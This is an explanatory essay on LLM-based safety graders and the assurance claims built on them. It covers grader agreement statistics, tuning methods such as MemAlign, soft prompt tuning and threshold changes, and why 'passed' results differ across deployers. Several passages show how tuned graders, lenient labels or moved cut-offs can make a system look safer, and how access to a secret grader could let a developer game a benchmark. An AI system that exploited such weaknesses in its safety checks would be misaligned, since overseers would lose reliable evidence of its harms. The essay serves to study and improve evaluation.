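# Locally tuned safety graders and the comparability of third-party AI assurance claims

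## What a safety grader does and what an assurance claim says

A safety grader is a language model, or a smaller classifier, that labels another AI system's outputs as safe or unsafe. Research papers often call it a judge or an evaluator. The grader applies a safety policy, which is a set of written rules for what the system may produce, and the share of outputs it flags as unsafe is the test result. Developers and testing organisations rely on graders because a modern safety test produces thousands of outputs, far more than people can read every time a system changes.

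Organisations that deploy AI systems can now adjust these graders to agree with labels written by their own staff. There are decent reasons to do this, since a homework helper for children and a writing tool for crime novelists should probably not follow the same rules. But an adjusted grader may classify different things as unsafe, and the customers, auditors and regulators who receive its results see only the word "passed". To judge what that word means, a reader needs to know how an ordinary test runs and what a full claim about it would contain.

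### One test from start to finish

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a public chatbot test run by MLCommons, a nonprofit association that builds AI benchmarks. The test uses 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified professional advice. Software sends each prompt to the chatbot, records the single reply, and passes both to the grader.

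The safety policy defines what counts as a violation. A reply may describe violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Financial, medical, legal and electoral advice is acceptable if it carries a disclaimer, and MLCommons instructs its human raters to ignore whether the advice is true. So a chatbot that recommends putting a whole pension into one company's shares breaks the policy unless it adds a disclaimer such as "consult a professional". This rule is easy to apply, but "unsafe" in the result means only "against this policy".

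The grader in this case is a group of language models whose verdicts MLCommons combines. Such models can give a probability that a reply is unsafe, and a cut-off turns that probability into a decision. If the probability is 0.4, the reply passes with a cut-off of 0.5 but is flagged with a cut-off of 0.3. The cut-off therefore helps to set the grader's decision line, the degree of harm at which it starts to call an output unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately made their threshold adjustable, and they chose a combination that misses as few violations as possible but raises many false alarms.

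A system's score is the share of its replies that are flagged. Many tests compare that score with a fixed pass mark, the highest rate of unsafe outputs at which a system still passes. AILuminate instead has five grades, most of them tied to a reference score taken from small, openly available models. If the reference score is 2%, a chatbot needs a score below 3%, which means fewer than 360 flagged replies, for a grade of "Good" or better. "Excellent" allows at most 12 flagged replies regardless of the reference score. Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade for non-technical readers deciding whether to release or buy a system. A buyer who insists on "Good" has in effect chosen a pass mark, and a supplier with that grade can say in its brochure that its system passed.

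Companies' internal tests work in much the same way. In the system card it released with GPT-5, OpenAI describes language models that check each output against the company's own policy.

Ghosh and colleagues grant that human reading usually gives the best labels, but they found it hard to scale and repeat. Having three raters judge each of 12,000 replies would take 36,000 judgements, or 600 hours at a minute each, for one run of one system. People therefore check a sample. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that answer from retrieved documents, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 graded 6,920 responses and people checked 100. The grader judged whether a response matched an expected unsafe answer, which is a narrower question than whether it was harmful. It returned no label in about 5% of cases, and the researchers counted those as "false". That may well be the right default,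 but it decided the verdict on about 350 responses.

### Checking a grader against people

Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with the labels people have already given the same outputs. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 outputs, 50 of which people labelled unsafe.

| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Grader: safe | 10 | 912 | 922 |
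| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of outputs on which the grader and people agree, here (40 + 912) / 1,000, or 95.2%. A grader that never flags anything would score almost as high, at 95%, because it would agree with people on all 950 safe outputs.

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that the grader flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of safe outputs that it leaves unflagged, here 912 of 950, or 96%. The grader that never flags anything has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of zero, which shows that it is useless.

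Cohen's kappa is the single figure that papers report most often. It corrects agreement for what chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.952, and p_e is the agreement expected if the grader and people assigned labels independently, with their overall rates unchanged. Both would assign "unsafe" with probability 0.078 × 0.05 and "safe" with probability 0.922 × 0.95, so p_e is about 0.88. Kappa is then 0.072 / 0.12, or 0.60. It is exactly zero for the grader that never flags anything.

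The errors also affect the test result. People found 5% of the outputs unsafe, and the grader flagged 7.8%. If the limit is 6%, this system passes on the human labels but fails on the grader's.

Kappa does not show whether a grader's errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses, and this matters when the grader is used to set a pass mark. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, reports a high kappa of 0.811 from a check of 500 outputs. The grader made 43 false alarms and only 3 misses. All 43 false alarms were replies that began with a refusal and then discussed the dangerous topic harmlessly. The researchers conclude that their published rates of unsafe output are upper bounds, which seems fair for outputs like the ones they checked. A grader with 3 false alarms and 43 misses would have the same accuracy and could have as high a kappa, but it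 would make systems look safer than they are.

An overall agreement score can also hide poor agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three graders with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappa was 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but on individual criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, it ranged from 0.34 to a perfect 1.00.

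People disagree with each other, so a kappa of 1.00 is not a realistic target for a grader. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.76 and with the grader at 0.71, and the paper concludes that the grader agrees with people about as consistently as they agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which did not deal with safety in particular, tested 54 language-model judges and found that 36 had scores that correlated well with human scores, but only 27 of those also matched people on kappa. The kappa test is needed because correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that is always one notch stricter than people can correlate with them perfectly.

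All of these statistics measure agreement with a particular set of raters' labels. If a company's raters mark replies as safe that most outsiders would call dangerous, a grader that accurately reproduces those labels will still have a kappa near 1.

### Who tests, and what the words mean

Several parties have a stake in a test, as an invented benefits helpline shows. The developer is the laboratory that trains the underlying language model. A software firm builds the helpline on that model, sells it under its own name and runs it for its customers, so it is both provider and deployer. The buyer is the city council that pays for the service. An auditor examines the helpline and reports to people who cannot examine it themselves. "Provider" also has a legal meaning in Europe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names Anthropic Ireland, Limited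 as the provider of the company's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area.

The standard terms for who does the testing come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO/IEC, the two main international standards bodies. First-party assessment is done by the provider of the thing being tested. Second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, and ISO/IEC also includes consumer-protection regulators here. Third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still doing first-party assessment. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test, which requires assessors to come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally,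 that test would allow a separate department of the same company to count as a third party, and the ISO/IEC definition would not.

The terms "evaluation", "audit" and "assurance" overlap and are often used loosely. An evaluation is any measurement of how a system behaves, such as the run of 12,000 prompts above. An audit checks a system against set criteria and reports the findings. For assurance, Kim and colleagues borrow a distinction from business accounting, where an audit verifies a company's statements and records, while assurance also examines the processes that produced them. In AI, they say, audits look at outcomes, mostly after deployment, and tend to be punitive, while assurance looks at both outcomes and processes throughout a system's life and aims to improve the system. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both. The distinction matters for graders because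 an auditor in the narrow sense could confirm that 1.4% of replies were flagged without checking who wrote the labels behind the grader.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, and lists developers and deployers among those who can do it, so the term "assurance" does not imply an outsider.

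Conformity assessment, as ISO/IEC defines it, is the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, and it can end in failure. The glossary of Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project, repeats the ISO/IEC wording for three related terms. Its *Attestation* entry defines an attestation as a statement that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of the requirements, which does not by itself give a legal guarantee. A provider's attestation about its own product is a declaration. Under the *Certification* entry, only a third party's attestation about the object is a certification. The *Accreditation* entry defines accreditation as a third party's attestation that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent. When the UK government surveyed accreditation in September 2025, certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the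 national accreditation service, issued any of them.

### The parts of an assurance claim

An assurance claim is a statement, made to people who did not run the test, that a system met a safety criterion. A complete claim for the helpline might read as follows.

> Version 3.2 of the helpline, with its content filter on, answered 2,000 prompts taken from last spring's customer conversations. Grader G scored the replies against version 4 of our safety policy, with a cut-off of 0.5. On 300 older replies that three of our staff had labelled, the grader missed 20 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 1 of the 200 safe ones. It flagged 28 of the 2,000 new replies, or 1.4%, which is below the 2% maximum we had set in advance for a pass. A consultancy ran the test on our instructions.

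That claim has seven parts: the system version, the test items, the safety policy, the grader, the labels, the pass mark and the assessor. Changing any of them may change the result, even if the helpline is just as safe for its users as before.

The system version depends on the safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards, so Anthropic has to note which of the two each evaluation used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety evaluations of the model without its system-level safeguards. Such results are for a different system from the product most users encounter.

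The choice of test items can raise or lower a score. Ghosh and colleagues' prompts do not cover expert attackers, and they warn that an expert adapting to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe replies. OpenAI built its main benchmark around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so its error rates are a poor guide to performance in everyday traffic. OpenAI also cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores from its older cards directly with those from its new ones.

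The grader and the labels are the hardest parts for an outsider to see. MLCommons keeps the exact models in its grader secret because a developer who had them could use them to filter a chatbot's replies and get a perfect score even if the chatbot wasn't perfectly safe. It does disclose that two contractors supplied the human labels and that a majority of three raters decided each one. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons promises fuller records for a related benchmark, including datasets, configurations, run logs and grader versions. An auditor could reconstruct much of a claim from those records, but someone reading a sales page has none of them.

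An "independent" assessor can do one of two different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, separates assessments that confirm a developer's work from those that test its robustness. In the first, outsiders examine the developer's own evaluations and may re-run them with the same prompts and scoring. In the second, they use their own methods. Outsiders doing the first job can honestly report that a system passed, even though they have confirmed only that the developer's grader gives the result the developer reported.

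The usual short form, "passed independent safety testing", specifies none of the seven parts fully. "Passed" implies a pass mark but not its level. "Independent" describes the assessor only loosely and could cover anyone from an accredited laboratory to the consultancy in the helpline example. "Safety" stands in for a policy that the reader has not seen. The claim omits the system version, the test items, the grader and the labels. For a long time, a charitable reader could fill those gaps by assuming that testers used roughly similar graders based on roughly similar ideas of harm. Readers cannot take that for granted once each deployer can tune the grader to its own staff's labels. It is then an open question whether "passed safety testing" has any shared meaning across organisations, or means only that a system met a standard its deployer helped to set.

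## How deployers tune a grader on their own labels

A deployer usually starts tuning because an off-the-shelf grader misjudges the deployer's cases, often by flagging harmless ones. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu ran six general-purpose language models as graders on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a sentence in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. A support service for young people could not use that grader without changing it. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items. These models are small and fairly old, but many deployers can afford to run only small models on every reply.

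Untuned graders can also misjudge requests in specialist settings. Databricks' *MemAlign* describes a user telling an AI agent to delete all the files in the home directory. The untuned grader rated the language appropriate and passed the request, while the experts saw malicious intent. Tuning to the experts' labels would make this grader stricter, so deployers can have reasons to tune other than getting easier tests.

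Language is a third reason. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models built for grading. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model correctly answered 85.3% of a set of general-knowledge questions in Spanish but 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that this tested chat and did not directly assess classification under a policy. A deployer with Yoruba-speaking users therefore has good reason to collect its own labels and test how well the grader classifies Yoruba text.

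### Writing the safety policy

The most open way to tune a grader is to give it a different safety policy, and OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard for this. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the models apply a policy supplied by the deployer to a piece of content and return a verdict with written reasoning. The deployer needs no labels to start, although its staff can keep revising the policy's wording until the verdicts match their own.

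A deployer can try to move gpt-oss-safeguard's decision boundary by editing a sentence in the policy, which leaves the model itself unchanged. An ordinary safety classifier has to be retrained to move that boundary, because it isn't given the policy and must infer it from thousands of labelled examples.

OpenAI tested how well the models apply policies by giving them several at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general-purpose models from which OpenAI built them. Accuracy on a single policy would be higher. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but if there were five and the errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each, or one error in seven. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands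 of good labels can still do better, and that the models are too slow and costly to run easily on everything that a large platform carries.

The policy is a document, so an auditor can read it, compare it with another company's and run it through the same model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made teen safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, so companies that use them unedited at least start from the same text. The model's written reasoning is less dependable evidence, since OpenAI warns that it can include language that does not reflect the policy. Changing the policy also may not change the model's verdicts, a problem that *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) examines.

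### Learning from labelled examples

Staff often find it easier to say that a verdict is wrong than to write the rule behind their objection. MLflow, an open-source toolkit for building and testing AI applications, has a feature called judge alignment that uses such corrections to tune a grader. The software company Databricks also offers the feature on its platform.

Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* describes three steps. The grader first labels a set of traces, which are records of what an application received and produced. Domain experts then review those traces and correct the labels, preferably with reasons. Finally, a single command produces a new grader that should agree better with the experts. The process requires at least ten labelled traces, but Databricks says 50 to 100 work better and recommends that at least 30% be negative examples.

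The feature works on graders the deployer has written and on built-in ones, including the one called Safety. Databricks' *Built-in LLM judges* describes that grader as checking whether content is free from harmful, offensive or toxic material. After alignment, what counts as harmful depends partly on the local labels, of which there may be only ten. One of Databricks' code examples gives the tuned grader a new name, but another does not. A results sheet headed "Safety" could therefore have come from either version.

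The optimiser, the program that turns corrections into a new grader, determines what changes inside the grader. MLflow's *Judge Alignment* lists three optimisers. SIMBA and GEPA rewrite the grader's instructions, while MemAlign, the current default, gives the grader a memory. Databricks' older *Align judges with humans* lists SIMBA as the default, so two companies that both used the default settings may have used different methods.

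MemAlign tunes a grader without changing its weights. A language model turns the experts' corrections into general guidelines. In the deleted-files case, the guideline is to judge safety by intent and not just by language. MemAlign also stores individual examples, especially ones the grader got wrong. For each new output, the grader receives all the guidelines and the most similar stored examples, five by default.

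MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)* shows how to print the guidelines, which an auditor could read much like a policy. But the guidelines may be only part of the standard the grader applies. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues tuned graders of machine-learning code and then removed the stored examples. On one criterion, the handling of missing data, full tuning had cut the grader's error by 89%, but the improvement disappeared when only the guidelines were left. An auditor who had read only that grader's guidelines would have missed the examples it needed to agree with its experts. Deployers can also remove feedback later, so the auditor needs a copy of the memory from the day of the test.

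Databricks says that alignment improves a grader's agreement with human assessments by 30 to 50%. MLflow gives the same range for a different quantity, the reduction in false positives and false negatives. If an untuned grader agrees with staff on 60% of outputs, raising that agreement by 30 to 50% brings it to 78–90%, but cutting the errors by 30 to 50% brings it to only 72–80%. Neither company cites a study for its figure. In both cases the human assessments come from whoever reviewed the deployer's traces, and the before-and-after test that both companies suggest measures agreement with those same people's labels.

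Databricks' more detailed results are more modest. Nosov and colleagues at Databricks had experts score 50 notebooks of generated code on nine criteria, and always tested the tuned graders on notebooks held back from tuning. Error fell by 74 to 89% on three criteria. The other six showed no statistically significant improvement, including the one on which the experts disagreed most. This study did not cover safety, but the original tests in *MemAlign* included safety data from the health-app company Flo Health, labelled by medical experts. After up to 50 training examples, MemAlign roughly tied with rival optimisers on unseen safety cases.

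Automatic tuning did less well in an independent comparison. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of building a grader for the research organisation RAND, using material that included 596 model responses from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A single plain rubric did best overall. Optimisation with DSPy, the software library that also supplies SIMBA and GEPA, did poorly and often overfitted, learning quirks of the tuning examples. However, Dev and colleagues used a different DSPy optimiser from SIMBA and GEPA and tuned it on synthetic examples. A deployer with good human labels might do better, but should test this.

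### Training virtual tokens or weights

A deployer with thousands of labels can go further and train part of the grader. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, used a method called soft prompt tuning, which falls somewhere between rewriting a prompt and retraining a model. A language model converts each piece of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Soft prompt tuning places extra vectors, known as virtual tokens, in front of that input:

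(p₁, …, p₃₂, e₁, …, eₙ)

The e's represent the instructions and the reply to be graded. The p's are the 32 virtual tokens, which don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts only the p's, not the model's weights, to make the grader more likely to give the same score as the human.

The labels came from FairBotBench, a collection of conversations with shopping chatbots. Three annotators scored each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 (best) for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Janusko and colleagues trained on 9,615 samples and tested on 1,941 others, using the rounded average of the annotators' scores as the correct answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa and falls below 0 when the disagreement is systematic.

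Agreement rose in all twelve combinations of four models and three qualities. For the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, it rose from −0.754 to 0.735 on toxicity. Much of that gain probably came from correcting poor use of the scale rather than from a change of standard, because the untuned Qwen models mostly gave toxicity scores of 1 and 2, whereas people mostly gave 4s and 5s. Clearer instructions could also raise agreement a lot without any training. When the researchers gave the larger Qwen 3.5 9B the annotators' full guidelines instead of a short rubric, its agreement on toxicity rose from −0.398 to 0.757. Training still produced higher agreement than the full guidelines, but the published figures slightly overstate its benefit because they use whichever of two training set-ups did better on the test data.

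In the condition most relevant to assurance claims, Janusko and colleagues removed the written rubric and left the virtual tokens as the model's only information about the task. Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people about as well as before, while Llama 3.1 8B's agreement on toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583. At least one grader could therefore apply a standard without a written policy. An auditor can't assume that a company's policy document describes what such a grader does.

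Janusko and colleagues suggest that the virtual tokens may move the boundaries between adjacent scores, correct a model that applies the scale in reverse, or change how much weight the model gives to different cues. Their experiments cannot separate these effects. The difference matters for comparability because agreement rises whether tuning sets a new standard by moving a boundary or repairs the grader by correcting its scale. Some of what the graders learned carried over to other material. Every tuned toxicity grader improved on ToxiGen, a separate set of 940 annotated texts, although the best reached only 0.619.

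Nobody can read a policy from 32 vectors, or from the far more numerous weights that change when a deployer retrains a whole model. An auditor can still test how the grader behaves. Deployers can store virtual tokens separately from the model, so an auditor who obtains both can grade the same outputs with and without the tokens and see which verdicts change. The auditor should also ask for the training labels, which are the closest thing to a policy when a grader has no rubric.

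### Moving the cut-off

A deployer can also change only the score at which an output fails, without changing the grader or its policy. Microsoft documents this setting for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, where graders for violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate give each output a severity from 0 to 7. An output passes if its severity is at or below a threshold. The default is 3, and Microsoft's sample code from 2025 shows that users can change it. A deployer with local labels can choose the threshold whose pass/fail results best match them.

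On the violence scale, levels 2 and 3 cover violent terms without graphic detail. Levels 4 and 5 include threats of violence and moderately gory instructions for harming particular people, all of which would pass at a threshold of 5. Microsoft defines the defect rate as the percentage of test cases that score above the threshold. Suppose that 940 of 1,000 replies score 3 or less, 50 score 4 or 5, and 10 score 6 or 7. The same replies would then give a defect rate of 6% at the default threshold of 3 and 1% at a threshold of 5.

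This change is the easiest to detect afterwards. Foundry's output lists the score and threshold for every reply, so anyone with those records can recalculate the rate at a threshold of 3, but a customer with only the 1% figure doesn't have enough information to do so.

### Three things called calibration

Companies often call tuning "calibration", but people who work with graders use that word for at least three different things, only one of which changes the standard.

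The first is making a grader's confidence match how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. Hu's six general-purpose models were on average 94% confident and 74% accurate. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of the grader's probability p by a constant T:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = (1/T) × log(p / (1 − p))

If T is 5, a 99% probability that a reply is unsafe becomes about 71%, while a probability of 50% stays where it is. Hu fitted one T for each model and reduced the calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. No verdict changed, because the graders simply chose whichever label was more probable. (A deployer that uses a cut-off other than 50% has to rescale the cut-off as well, or some verdicts will flip.)

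Calibration can also mean correcting a measured rate for the grader's known errors. In the earlier table of 1,000 outputs, someone who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the 5% that people found unsafe from the 7.8% that the grader flagged. This changes the reported rate but not the verdicts on individual outputs. The correction relies on whatever standard the human labelers applied.

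The third meaning of calibration is moving the decision line until the grader agrees with a chosen group of people. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word in roughly this way when it says that model-based graders need calibration with human graders. If those humans are a deployer's own staff, and they tolerate more than the untuned grader did, calibration makes the test more lenient. "We calibrated our grader against human experts" could truthfully describe any of the three procedures, so a buyer should ask whether any verdicts changed and whose labels the grader was tuned to match.

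### What ten labels can show

Whichever method they use, deployers should test the tuned grader on labelled outputs that they kept out of the tuning. Databricks found that MemAlign often exceeded 90% on examples it had already seen, which is expected because the method stores examples. A small label set leaves few examples for a fair test. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 of its 30 human-labelled samples to tune a grader and the other 10 to test it. The grader's average alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, and it was then used to grade all the remaining test questions.

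Suppose that a tuned safety grader agrees with staff on all ten held-out outputs. If its true rate of agreement is p, the chance of ten agreements in a row is p¹⁰. The lower end of an exact two-sided 95% interval is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

A grader that disagrees with staff on 31% of all outputs could thus still get a perfect score on ten. A single disagreement reduces the lower limit on agreement further, and that limit rises only slowly as the test set grows.

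| Held-out outputs | Lower limit if all agree | Lower limit if all but one agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 55% |
| 20 | 83% | 75% |
| 50 | 93% | 89% |
| 100 | 96% | 95% |

The estimate of sensitivity is even less certain, because only the unsafe outputs count towards it. If three of the ten outputs are unsafe and the grader flags all three, the lower limit for its sensitivity is 0.025^(1/3), or 29%, so it could still be missing about seven in ten unsafe outputs.

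These calculations also assume that the held-out outputs are a random sample of those the grader will score in use. Databricks advises deployers to cover edge cases as well as common ones, which is sensible for tuning but makes the collection less representative as a test. A random sample has to be large, because unsafe outputs are usually rare. To show with this method that sensitivity is at least 95%, a grader has to flag 72 unsafe outputs without missing one. If 5% of outputs are unsafe, staff would need to read about 1,440 randomly chosen outputs to find that many.

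## What makes two safety results comparable

Two safety results are comparable if a reader can infer from them which system is safer, or that both systems met the same standard. If a deployer's staff read all 1,440 outputs and its grader then catches every unsafe one, the deployer has good evidence that the grader reproduces its staff's judgements. Someone choosing between two suppliers needs different evidence, because results from two excellent graders may still not be comparable.

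In metrology, the science of measurement, results are comparable when they trace back to the same reference, according to the entry *metrological comparability of measurement results* in the international vocabulary published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The distances from Paris to London and from the Earth to the Moon are comparable because both trace back to the metre, although one is about a thousand times the other. A tuned grader's reference is its set of local labels, so two deployers that tune to their own staff's labels have different references, even if both report a percentage under the heading "unsafe".

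### What a good test can leave open

Two safety results can each be reliable without being comparable. A test is reliable if repeating it gives much the same answer. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014) is a chapter in the main American standards for testing, published by the American Educational Research Association and two other bodies. It counts differences between qualified raters as a source of error. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same thinking to LLM graders. It first checks whether a grader's scores stay consistent when its prompt changes, and only then compares the grader with people. But a grader can be consistently strict or consistently lenient, and repeating the test will not show which. Reproducing a deployer's figure with the deployer's own grader will not show an auditor this either.

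Whether a result is valid depends on the conclusion drawn from it. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of a score for a given use. A flagged rate of 1.4% may be good evidence that a helpline follows its own safety policy but poor evidence that it is safer than a rival. Results can also be comparable without being valid. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a policy under which a reply is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". If every company applied that rule identically, their results would be comparable but would have nothing to do with safety.

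A grader's agreement with human labels can depend heavily on who the labellers are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news article summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had all scored. One language model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Using a model 64 times larger improved agreement with the experts but left agreement with the crowdworkers close to zero. Narayanan cannot say why the panels differed, because the experts had seen each other's first-round scores and the crowdworkers had not. The study also tested judgements of summaries rather than of safety.

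### The same output, the same verdict

Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance, and test scores must meet it to be compared fairly between groups of people. Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, explains that the attribute being measured must relate to the test responses in the same way in every group. One of the paper's examples is a dementia screening test that asks patients to repeat "no ifs, ands, or buts". The literal Spanish translation is easier to say, so a Spanish speaker is more likely to score the point than an English speaker with equally good cognition.

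Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, give the formal version:

p(X | θ, g) = p(X | θ)

In psychology, X is the test score, θ is the person's ability and g is the group. For a safety test, X can be the grader's verdict, θ the harmfulness of the output, and g the system and deployer that the output came from. The equation requires that equally harmful outputs have the same chance of being flagged, whichever system produced them and whichever deployer runs the test. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests meant for humans, treats invariance as necessary for any valid comparison between populations.

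Two safety results may not be comparable even if the same grader produced them. Chouldechova and colleagues studied attack success rates, the share of attempts to provoke bad behaviour that a grader counts as successful. In their example, two systems each behave badly in half of all cases and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader correctly identifies 76% of bad behaviour (its sensitivity) and 84% of acceptable behaviour (its specificity) on the first system, but 90% and 70% on the second. A similar problem has occurred in practice. Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 found that their graders often mistook one of its safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

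Local tuning adds a different kind of failure. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* sets out three levels of invariance that researchers use when comparing surveys across countries. At the lowest level, the same questions measure the idea in every country. At the next, a one-unit rise has the same meaning everywhere. The highest, scalar invariance, also requires the scale to start from the same point. Two locally tuned graders may well respond to the same kind of harm, and flag more as it gets worse, but start flagging at different points. *Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning*, a survey study, describes the equivalent problem in people as a group norm that makes members give systematically higher or lower ratings.

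That comparison assumes the deployers agree on what counts as harm and differ only in how much they tolerate. If one company labels for bad medical advice and another for offensive language, their graders measure different things, and adjusting the decision threshold will not make their results comparable.

### One system, two deployers

The choice of decision line can greatly change a safety result. Suppose that deployers A and B want to offer the same chatbot and test it on the same 1,000 outputs. Ten outputs are clearly harmful, 950 are harmless, and 40 are borderline because they suggest a dose of a common painkiller without telling the user to check the packet. Deployer A runs a service for people with liver disease, and its staff label the borderline outputs unsafe, for a total of 50 unsafe outputs. Deployer B sells sports equipment, and its staff label them safe, which leaves 10.

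Each company tunes a grader until it has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 against the company's own labels. If p is the share of outputs that staff label unsafe, the grader correctly flags a fraction Se of those and wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of the rest. The total flagged rate, q, is therefore:

q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

For A, p is 0.05, and q = 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0545.

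For B, p is 0.01, and q = 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0189.

| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that staff label unsafe | 50 | 10 |
| Unsafe outputs flagged | 45 | 9 |
| Safe outputs flagged (average) | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Flagged rate | 5.45% | 1.89% |
| Agreement with own labels | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Result with a 2% pass mark | Fail | Pass |

The same system fails at A and passes at B only because the labels for the 40 painkiller replies differ. The outputs, the pass mark and the graders' error rates are identical.

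The agreement figures don't reveal this. Kappa does differ, but only because it depends on how common unsafe labels are, so B's grader gets a lower kappa despite having the same sensitivity and specificity as A's. Even testing one company's grader on the other's labels could look reassuring. If errors fall evenly within each kind of output, B's grader would agree with A's labels on 95% of outputs, but its sensitivity against those labels would be only 19% because it would miss nearly all of the painkiller replies.

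### Correcting for the graders' errors

A statistician could fairly object that the companies should correct both flagged rates for the graders' known errors before anyone compares them, especially B's, since more than half of its flags are false alarms. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and since 1978 they have been able to correct for the test's errors with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this estimator for language-model graders, together with a confidence interval.

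*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the formula from the equation for q. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives:

q = (Se + Sp − 1)p + (1 − Sp)

Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by Se + Sp − 1 gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For A, this is (0.0545 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 5%. For B, it is (0.0189 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 1%.

The corrected rates of 5% and 1% exactly match the shares that the two companies' staff labelled unsafe. The correction has also widened the gap between the companies from 3.56 to 4 percentage points. The sensitivity and specificity came from local labels, so the formula can only recover the local standard. Chouldechova and colleagues say that two rates can be meaningfully compared if the quantities behind them are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate validly measures its own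 quantity. Rogan–Gladen improves the measurement of each quantity, but A and B are estimating different quantities, and closing the gap would take labels that both companies share.

The formula can also fail within one company. It is undefined when Se + Sp equals 1, because such a grader flags safe and unsafe outputs equally often. It gives a negative rate when the grader flags fewer outputs than its false-alarm rate predicts. The grader in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a specificity of 0.968, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the flagged rate fell below 3.2%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, reports a batch in which the grader flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, which no correction could have recovered.

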